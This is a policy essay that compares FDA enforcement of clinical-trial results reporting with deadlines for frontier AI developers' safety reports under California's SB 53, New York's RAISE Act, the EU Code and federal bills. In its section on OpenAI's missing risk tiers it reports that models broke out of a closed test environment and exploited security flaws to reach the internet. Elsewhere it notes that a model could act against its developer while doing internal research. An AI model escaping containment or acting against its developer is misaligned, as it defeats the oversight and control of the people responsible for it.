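It is less clear why three-quarters of the reminded sponsors still didn't report. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two Hogan Lovells lawyers said that sponsors may not know about the duty, or that the deadline "may slip their minds". A reminder should fix both problems, so other causes must have mattered too. An email doesn't give sponsors the staff time to prepare the results. This one also came from researchers with no power over the recipients, who could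 easily have ignored it as just another survey.

In a 2023 study at the German trials registry, most researchers who were emailed again did not complete the task, though it was an easier one, finishing a registration form they had already started. Five weeks after the email, 11% of the trials had completed their registrations, compared with 4% of trials whose researchers got no email, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*.

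### From a warning to a fine

The FDA first sends the sponsor a letter, called a pre-notice, warning that a trial's results appear to be missing. If the sponsor doesn't fix the problem, the FDA can issue a public notice of noncompliance, a formal finding that the sponsor broke the law, and can then impose a fine.

Enforcement can be slow. On 17 March 2026 the FDA (2026) sent a pre-notice to Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company, about a trial of a medicine for nausea in pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered results in the registry's system in June 2022 but had never completed the submission. The FDA asked for a reply within 30 days and planned to review the trial again after that. In October it sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. Duchesnay's letter came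 about seven months after the pre-notice and more than four years after the company had begun entering the results.

The law allows a fine of up to $10,000 in total for all the violations in one proceeding. A further fine of up to $10,000 a day begins only if the sponsor still hasn't reported 30 days after the notice of noncompliance. The government raises both limits each year for inflation.

Suppose a sponsor's results were due on 1 January 2024, and it gets a notice of noncompliance on 1 August 2026. If it reports on 25 August, more than two and a half years late, it can owe at most $10,000 before adjustment for inflation. If it waits until 30 September, it can owe about $310,000. The widely quoted daily fine therefore gives sponsors a strong reason to report once they get a notice, but very little reason to meet the original deadline, because they can wait to see whether the FDA writes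 to them.

### What sponsors do after a warning

Most sponsors report their results after the FDA warns them. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used a freedom of information request to obtain every pre-notice, or warning, that the FDA had sent from 2013 to April 2021. Of the 58 pre-notices, 57 were about missing results. By August 2021, more than 90% of those 57 recipients had reported. Those who reported after the warning took a median of about three weeks.

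The FDA's own figures are consistent with this. In December 2023, Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, wrote in *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight* that more than 90% of over 100 pre-notices had led sponsors to deal with the problem. That share may include a few sponsors who showed that they owed no results.

Neither count has a comparison group, and some of these sponsors would have reported without a letter. The earliest recipients also had about eight years to report. Still, the speed is hard to explain without the letters. If half of those who reported did so within about three weeks, that is at least 40% of all recipients, compared with 14% in six months for the sponsors Maruani and colleagues did not contact. Those were different trials in different years, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure the effect of a warning. The FDA also writes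 only after its staff have checked that the law seems to cover the trial, which removes the common excuse that it doesn't. But it tends to choose sponsors that break the rules often, and they should be harder to persuade than most.

Public notices have usually worked quickly too. Ramachandran and colleagues found that the first three recipients all reported within a month. One of them, an individual researcher, submitted results a day after the FDA posted the notice, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

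| Step | Public? | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-notice | Since December 2023 | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | Yes | 8 from 2021 to April 2026 |
| Fine | Yes | None recorded |

The first two totals come from *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The October letters to Duchesnay and Addex would bring the number of notices to ten. In April 2026, Al-Faruque found that the FDA's website listed no fines in the previous five years, and a July copy of the table in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* still listed none.

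The FDA did not publish its pre-notices until December 2023, so most of the early success came from private letters. But the recipients knew that a public notice and a fine could follow. The low cost of posting results probably helped too.

A legal duty may also have some effect when nobody enforces it. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results in the registry for 46% of 1,091 trials, and compared this with 77% in an earlier study of trials that had to report under federal rules. The two groups differed in other ways, including how many had commercial sponsors, so the duty may not explain all of the 31-point gap.

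### Why the FDA sends so few warnings

In early 2021, nearly 3,000 trials that had ended in the previous four years were missing required results, according to Ramachandran and colleagues. The FDA had sent 57 letters about missing results, called pre-notices, in eight years. None went to a federal agency, although government bodies run many of the late trials. The FDA then sent about 174 more pre-notices in the five years to April 2026. At that rate of roughly 35 a year, sending one for each of 3,000 trials would take more than 80 years.

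The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned the FDA in 2023 to send at least 250 a year. The FDA (2024) refused. It said no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so its staff must check confidential files by hand, which takes them away from other inspections. The FDA did agree to publish its pre-notices, and had already begun to do so.

The FDA had similar reasons for avoiding fines. It must prove the violation, identify witnesses and give the sponsor a right to a hearing before an administrative judge. The sponsor can then appeal to a board in the health department and after that to a federal court. The process takes a lot of work for a $10,000 fine, and the sponsor will probably report once it gets a letter.

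That explains why the FDA doesn't fine a sponsor that responds to a warning, but not why it warns so few sponsors when it calls the letters "very effective". Sending warnings would be easier for an AI regulator because there are only about a dozen leading developers. Its staff could check every major release by hand and write to every developer whose safety report was missing.

The FDA and the petitioners also disagreed about which trials to pursue first. UAEM wanted to give the highest priority to trials of widely used drugs, because more patients depend on them. The FDA puts unapproved products first, because doctors can already read an approved drug's label and the agency's published reviews of it. Those reviews are fuller than a registry entry, but reviews written before approval can't cover trials that ended later, so the FDA's argument is weaker for phase 4 trials.

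The FDA reported that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few breaches of the reporting rules, but the inspected sponsors were probably not typical. Many were applying to sell a product and had staff who deal with regulators. In the FDA's own 2026 count, about 30% of the trials very likely to be covered by the rules had no reported results. Fewer than 5% of the pre-notices came from inspections or complaints, and the FDA found most of the others by searching its data.

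### The March 2026 messages

On 30 March 2026 the FDA made a much broader attempt, sending messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It asked them to comply voluntarily before it considered further action. This was probably the first time most of the institutions had heard from the FDA about reporting results, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) by TranspariMED, a campaign group for trial transparency.

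Not all the recipients were at fault. The FDA also wrote to sponsors whose results might still be going through the registry's quality checks. Citeline, which sells trial data and compliance services, advised recipients in *The FDA and Trial Results* to check whether they had a current certification of delay.

Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, thought Commissioner Makary's charge of suppression might be true in a limited number of cases. In their experience, though, most late reports come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible, and sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. As lawyers who advise sponsors, they have a reason to take the kinder view, but the quick response to pre-notices supports it, because a company determined to hide a result would be less likely to post it three weeks after a letter.

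No figures on the response to the March messages seem to be public. If the messages worked as well as the emails in the 2014 trial, they would have produced about 300 extra sets of results by the end of September. They may have worked better than those emails, because the sender could impose a fine. They may have worked less well than the FDA's individual pre-notices, because a sponsor that knows 2,200 others got the same message may feel less exposed.

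Even a full count would leave the messages' effect uncertain, because the FDA sent them to every sponsor at once. It could have sent them to a randomly chosen half of the sponsors in March and to the rest in September. Comparing the two halves in the summer would have shown how many results the messages produced, and every sponsor would still have received one. A regulator with thousands of late reports can run this test with little extra effort. With a dozen AI developers, the groups would be too small to show anything but a very large effect.

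Makary had left the FDA by June, when Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) called him the former commissioner. The October letters show that the agency kept pursuing at least some cases after he left.

### Public rankings and a parliamentary committee

Outsiders can name late sponsors without waiting for the regulator. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford runs the FDAAA TrialsTracker, which lists overdue trials and ranks their sponsors. It also compares the total fines the government could have imposed with the amount the government has collected. The total of possible fines is best read as a criticism of the FDA rather than as money that sponsors owe, because the daily fine can't begin until the FDA has issued a notice.

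American trial reporting didn't clearly improve after the rankings became public, and the share of trials reported on time levelled off in mid-2018. That share might have fallen without the tracker, but there is no sign that the rankings alone led to a steady rise.

The campaign group UAEM used the rankings more directly by contacting 39 sponsors with many overdue trials. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026 (UAEM, *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*, 2026). Some sponsors improved noticeably, while others stayed the same or got worse. This is a small change over a short period, and UAEM mentions no comparison group. Sponsors chosen for their poor records will often improve a little without any outreach, because some of their overdue reports were already on their way.

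Public naming seems to have worked better in Europe, where it had political support. The Oxford group launched a similar tracker for the EU register in 2018, when universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11% of their due trials. Campaigners used it to press for change, and in 2019 a British parliamentary committee wrote to universities about their missing results. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* credits the tracker and the campaign with eventually getting policymakers to demand change, after which research institutions rapidly improved their reporting.

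The low starting level makes this plausible. Universities that had reported almost nothing could improve a great deal by assigning someone to the job, and a vice-chancellor can't easily ignore a letter from a committee of MPs. But the tracker, the campaign and the letters all put pressure on the same institutions at about the same time, so comparing reporting rates before and after can't show which mattered. A better test would compare British universities with similar ones in countries where no parliament intervened. The tracker named universities across Europe, though, so this comparison would measure the effect of the letters but not of the naming.

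Campaigners can also publicly criticise the regulator. A study discussed in May 2026 found that half of all medicine trials in Europe were violating the newer EU transparency law. In June, 20 health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency to demand action, and in July the agency announced a range of measures. Bruckner (2026) reports in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that the agency had started to carry them out by November. The sequence suggests that the pressure worked on the agency, but it is too early to know whether sponsors will report more.

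### When the funder enforces the rule

A funder can withhold a researcher's next grant, which is simpler than imposing a fine. Under the 2007 law, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, can and should withhold money from grant holders who don't report. Ramachandran and colleagues found that the NIH had historically declined to act on its own. As far as they knew, it first publicly acknowledged a specific trial's violation of the law in 2021, when it added a violation notice to a registry entry after the FDA had acted.

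In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department audited 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 and 2020. Researchers had reported results on time for 35 trials, late for 12, and not at all for 25. The auditors found that the NIH had taken little action against those who broke the rules and had continued to fund new research by people with overdue results.

An audit like this is good evidence about how a funder behaves, because the auditors can see its internal records as well as the registry. It is weaker evidence about whether withholding grants would work, since the NIH had hardly tried it. The 49% on-time share is higher than the 34% for universities and other non-government sponsors in the 2019 count, but the audit covered only 72 trials and chose them by different rules, so the gap may be due to chance or to how the trials were selected.

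Reporting of NIH-funded trials has still improved. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, writing as head of the FDA's drug centre, described a 2025 study he co-authored that compared reporting before and after the stricter rules of 2017. Rates rose, particularly for NIH-funded studies, although many trials still broke the rules. Universities were also hiring registry staff and adopting reporting policies in those years, so the threat to their grants may have mattered even though the NIH rarely carried it out. The threat's effect would be easier to judge if the NIH began withholding grants from some universities before others and researchers compared how quickly each group cleared its overdue trials.

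## Timing rules for AI developers, checked against the trial evidence

American trial sponsors have had a legal deadline for reporting results since 2007, and California has had one for large AI developers' safety reports since January 2026. Its law, SB 53, requires them to publish a report on a new frontier model (roughly, one of the largest models) by the day they deploy it. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. The European Union has a voluntary code, and members of Congress have proposed several bills.

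### What the rules require

SB 53's reporting duty, now in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, applies when a developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish this information in a system card or model card.

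The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter, but the governor negotiated changes with legislators and signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended law has the same computing threshold and deadline as California's (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Legislators left out third-party audits and lowered the fines (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

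In Europe, safety reports go mainly to a regulator. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign it to giving the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a "Model Report" by the time they place a model on the EU market. A company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it promptly supplies an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. Companies publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

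| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same | Placing a model on the EU market | Same as California |
| Deadline | At or before deployment | Same | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later on conditions | At or before deployment |
| Audience | Public | Public | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Public |
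| Content | Basic facts; large developers add risk assessments and results | Similar to California | Risk analysis and safeguards | Basic facts, risk assessments and results |
| Exceptions | Redactions, with reasons | Redactions | Late delivery; cuts to the public summary | Redactions; delay for confidential deployments |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the code; under the EU AI Act, 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

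### The federal bills

The table covers the version of the FRONTIER Act that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. It now competes with two other bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared on 4 December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

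None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's deadline could stay in force alongside a federal one. Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This is a recent change, since a Senate draft reported in September would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

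A licensing system would still need a publication deadline. The FDA had seen the failed trials of the antidepressant vilazodone when it approved the drug, but doctors reading the journals had not. An AI regulator could likewise read every test result and approve a model while the model's users knew very little about them.

### Who decides when the clock starts

Under SB 53, a model is deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party, whatever the subscription price and even if the model is labeled a "preview". By that definition, OpenAI's Deep Research report would have been due when the first $200-a-month subscribers got the tool, 23 days before OpenAI published the report.

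An exception applies if the developer shares the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and the FRONTIER Act has the same one. Without it, developers would have to publish a report before sending a model to an outside tester. But Google described its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a way to collect feedback, which sounds much like evaluation. A developer would struggle to claim the exception for a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, but the claim would be harder to reject for a preview with 5,000 business customers who had all agreed to send comments.

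Changes to existing models leave more room for delay. Under SB 53, each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. European trials suggest that letting developers decide this is risky. Trial sponsors entered the completion dates that set their own reporting deadlines, and trials without a date were much less likely to have results.

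The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) handles this better, because it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the criteria for a substantial modification. But the bill's own definition is circular. It covers a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, so someone must first judge whether a new assessment is necessary. GPT-5.4 Pro, which was probably an existing model with extra software around it, could be judged either way.

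### Who has to report

A computing threshold removes one excuse for not reporting. OpenAI declined to publish a card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", meaning that other models were better. Under the new laws, whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on how much computing went into it, not on how it compares with its rivals. The FRONTIER text also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning.

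However, the developer usually keeps that number private, so an outsider who finds a model without a report can't be sure the developer owed one. Researchers and the FDA have had the same trouble working out which trials the 2007 law covers. An AI law could avoid much of this trouble by making developers publish whether each model is above the threshold.

The threshold will also become outdated as training methods improve. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve that every year. In two years another developer could train an equally dangerous model with 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations and owe no report. The July FRONTIER text directs the Commerce Department to take such advances into account, but only allows it to raise the threshold, which would exempt more models. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* also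 notes this restriction. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

### What developers can hold back

Under SB 53, a developer can redact a report to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

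But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the full version to anyone. The July FRONTIER text would require developers to give the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of each report, so an official could check whether the material a company removed was a weapon recipe or an embarrassing score. Signatories of the EU Code also have to give the AI Office an unredacted report, unless a national security law prevents it.

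The European Medicines Agency responded to heavy redaction of trial documents by requiring fewer documents and ending the option to defer publication. An AI regulator could make a similar trade by asking for a short list of results that developers can never redact, such as the final risk rating in each area, and being more lenient about redactions to the methods.

The FRONTIER text allows one delay with no time limit. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons must send its report to the Commerce Department at once, but it can postpone the public report until it deploys the model without those obligations. An American drug company that postpones its trial results by certifying that it is still developing a product gets at most two more years. A similar limit for AI developers, with extensions only on application, would stop public reports from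 being delayed indefinitely by default.

### A punctual report without its risk tiers

SB 53 leaves large developers to write many of their own rules. They must publish a safety framework and then comply with it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year by failing to follow its own framework.

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier had its own safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra included no tiers. OpenAI published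 Astra's card on the day of release, so a tracker that checked only dates would have recorded it as on time.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

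This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level in the older framework, and a reader learns about as much from that rating as from a tier. The answer is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no such category. Loss of control was already a known concern, since OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a closed test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

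The law's wording seems to support the Midas Project's position, at least on loss of control. A large developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and their results. The report looks incomplete if OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out. If it never assigned them, it apparently didn't follow its framework, and SB 53 allows a fine for that too. OpenAI could argue that its other evaluations amount to the same assessment. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on this.

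The dispute shows the problem with setting a deadline without a standard form. American trial sponsors have to fill in a table of serious adverse events, where a blank is easy to see. If California had a form with a line for each risk area in the developer's framework, anyone could have spotted the missing loss-of-control rating on launch day.

Punishing OpenAI for breaking an unusually specific framework could also encourage its rivals to write vaguer ones. Outsiders can check whether a company published four promised ratings, but it is almost impossible to show that a company failed to "consider relevant risks." The solution is to set a minimum for every company, as the July FRONTIER text would by having the Commerce Department write requirements for the frameworks.

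That bill would also make each large developer hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have to describe any material departure from the framework, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. Outsiders would know from such an audit whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers in private. New York dropped its audit requirement.

### Finding late reports and acting on them

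The Oxford group was able to build a public tracker of overdue trials because the American registry lists trials with their completion dates and results. SB 53's reporting section creates no equivalent list of models and due dates. The July FRONTIER text would create a public list of large developers registered with the government, but not of their models.

This gap is easy to fill for AI because there are few developers and they publicize their releases. A regulator could publish one table listing each model, its release date, the date of its report and any missing sections. The trial evidence suggests that the table alone may have a limited effect. After the Oxford tracker opened in 2018, the share of American trials reporting on time levelled off within months.

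California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, 2025) and does not appear to have brought a case under it so far. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement laws like SB 53, still treated some basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The absence of cases in the first 11 months doesn't mean much by itself, since the FDA took far longer to issue its first public notice.

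SB 53 was already in force in July when SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, reportedly without a model card. If that report is right, the model was above the computing threshold, and the company had published nothing else that met the requirement, the launch would be a plain breach of the deadline. That would be much easier to prove than the Midas Project's complaint, which depends on how one reads two OpenAI documents.

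A warning letter would be the cheapest first step. Most trial sponsors reported after they received one from the FDA. The fines in these laws are better suited to backing up a letter than to stopping a launch. If a developer published its report 22 days late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and earned an extra $3 million for each of those days by releasing early, it would gain $66 million. The maximum fine would be $1 million under SB 53, and about $22 million under the July FRONTIER text, which counts every day as a new violation. Even if the developer were certain to pay the larger fine, it would still profit from releasing early.

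European fines could be much larger. The maximum for breaking the AI Act, which is binding, is 3% of annual revenue, or $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue. A regulator would probably never impose the maximum for a report that arrived a few weeks late.

The daily fine in the FRONTIER text fixes one weakness in the trial rules, because it could start on the first day instead of only after a formal notice.

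### Publishing before, at or after release

Under all of these rules, a developer could publish its report on launch day, when it is too late for outsiders to affect the launch. Publishing two weeks earlier would let them look for mistakes while the developer could still fix the model or postpone its release. This might have helped with the GPT-6 Astra card, whose alignment section OpenAI revised six days after publication. With two weeks' notice, that revision would have come before anyone used the model, and the Midas Project could have asked about the missing tiers before the launch.

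Publishing early gives rivals advance notice of what the model can do and loses the developer two weeks of sales. The developer may also still be changing the model, so the report could describe a version that is never released. An objection also does little good unless someone has the power to act on it.

OpenAI's own proposal for federal rules has this last weakness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would therefore benefit if CAISI were late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a rule is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to keep up. An advance report makes the most sense for the few models near a serious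 danger threshold, where a government could use the time to stop the release.

The case for requiring publication at release is that anyone can see when a product becomes available, so nobody has to ask the company when the report was due. OpenAI has shown several times that it can publish a card on launch day.

A grace period gives testers time to finish and writers time to check their work. The EU's 15 business days are a cautious version, because the company has to send an interim report and the AI Office has to believe it is acting in good faith. The two best-known late reports of 2025 would both have missed that limit, although neither was a report to the AI Office and the code did not yet exist. Ignoring public holidays, OpenAI would have had until 21 February for Deep Research and published on 25 February. Google would have had until 15 April for Gemini 2.5 Pro and published on 16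 April. The limit is short enough to matter, but both companies could have met it if they had planned around it.

The end of the grace period could become the normal publication date. Drug companies submitted many of their trial results just before the one-year deadline. Developers that now publish on launch day might start taking the extra three weeks if a law offered them, and by then most of the public attention to a new model would be over. Limiting the grace period to appendices and full test descriptions, with the risk ratings due at launch, would give careful developers the time they need without letting anyone launch a model with no safety information.

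### Reports that do not wait for a release

A deadline that starts at release doesn't cover a model that only its developer uses. METR has argued since 2025 that such deadlines miss important risks. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against the developer's wishes while doing research with access to internal systems. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before launch, a launch-day report arrives four months after those risks began.

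Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover several models and don't depend on a launch. It published one in February 2026 and another in August. Such reports can become outdated quickly. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but under a six-monthly schedule the next full report would not be due until the following February.

The laws have started to cover internal use, but mostly through private reports to government. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The July FRONTIER text has a similar quarterly duty, but the Commerce Department must agree to any other schedule. That requirement is worth copying, since a party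 that can set its own schedule tends to justify a longer one.

Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would cover more specific information. Federal evaluators could ask developers for their internal measures of AI-driven development, including estimates of work completed without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. METR examined similar evidence at Anthropic but could not publish all of it.

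The best argument for confidential reports is that some details are dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model found a way into a power company's network could help someone repeat the attack. A regulator can read it without that risk and compare the evidence from several companies. But the vilazodone trials show the danger of giving only the regulator the full record. It is sensible to keep the method confidential and publish the conclusion by the normal deadline, with a statement that a government body has seen the rest.

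Incidents need shorter deadlines than either kind of report. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The July FRONTIER text sets the same limit, but shortens it to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These deadlines are realistic because the first report can be brief, and FRONTIER would let the developer amend it later.

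The definition of a reportable incident may cause more trouble than the number of hours allowed for reporting one. The Institute for Security and Technology compares these rules with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report.

### A public register of AI tests

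A public register modelled on ClinicalTrials.gov could let outsiders find tests that a developer ran and then left out of its report, which none of these rules would do. The developer would enter its test plan before final testing and add the results after release. Outsiders could then see which listed tests had no results, just as they can see which trials are overdue.

Developers don't want to reveal an unreleased model, so they could first publish only a hash of the plan (a string computed from its text), and then the plan itself on launch day. If a developer later changed even one word of the plan, the hash would no longer match. If the developer abandoned the model, the plan could become public after a fixed time, as the protocols of early-phase European drug trials do 30 months after the trial ends.

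A hash can't prove that the developer hadn't already run the tests in private. The register would also need results as well as plans, and a core set of compulsory tests, because in the incentive model by Dahm and colleagues, registration alone discouraged testing and still let companies hide bad results.

An AI register would be much cheaper to run than the medical one, which has more than 500,000 studies. If a dozen developers each made perhaps ten significant releases a year, it would get around 120 new entries, few enough for a small staff to read them all. The July FRONTIER text would already require machine-readable reports, so software could do the simplest checks, such as whether every planned test had a result.

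Getting developers to use the registry is the harder problem. Large customers could push them to register their test plans, as medical journals pushed researchers to register trials in 2005. If government departments and banks bought only models with a registered test plan, developers would have a commercial reason to register even before a law required it.

### Would strict deadlines make the reports worse?

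The main objection to a strict deadline is that developers would meet it with thin reports, or avoid it by calling their releases something else. There is some evidence for both. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was thin, perhaps because the company was in a hurry, while the Deep Research card was late and much fuller. SB 53 requires "summaries" but doesn't specify how detailed they should be, so a developer could probably comply in a couple of pages.

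But Google's thin model card was also late, so the delay did not give readers a better report. In medicine, registry entries, which had a deadline, gave fuller information on serious harms than journal articles, which had none. This is evidence against the idea that deadlines lead to empty reports. However, the registry also has a compulsory form, which probably explains most of the difference. A deadline without such a form could well produce the thin reports that critics expect.

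OpenAI did not use the "preview" label to delay its report on GPT-5.6. It published a card for the preview in June 2026, when SB 53 was in force. This is weak evidence that the law discourages relabelling, because it covers only one company, which had done the same for the GPT-4.5 preview before there was a law. Stronger evidence would be a developer that used to delay its reports for previews and stopped doing so in 2026. Google's cards might test this if someone established their original publication dates.

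A developer could also respond by running fewer of the tests that might produce bad news, and no outsider would notice. SB 53 offers limited protection against this because the developer writes the framework that determines which assessments it must carry out. The SAFE AI Act would offer more because government evaluators would run their own tests, and could test for problems the developer had chosen not to look for.
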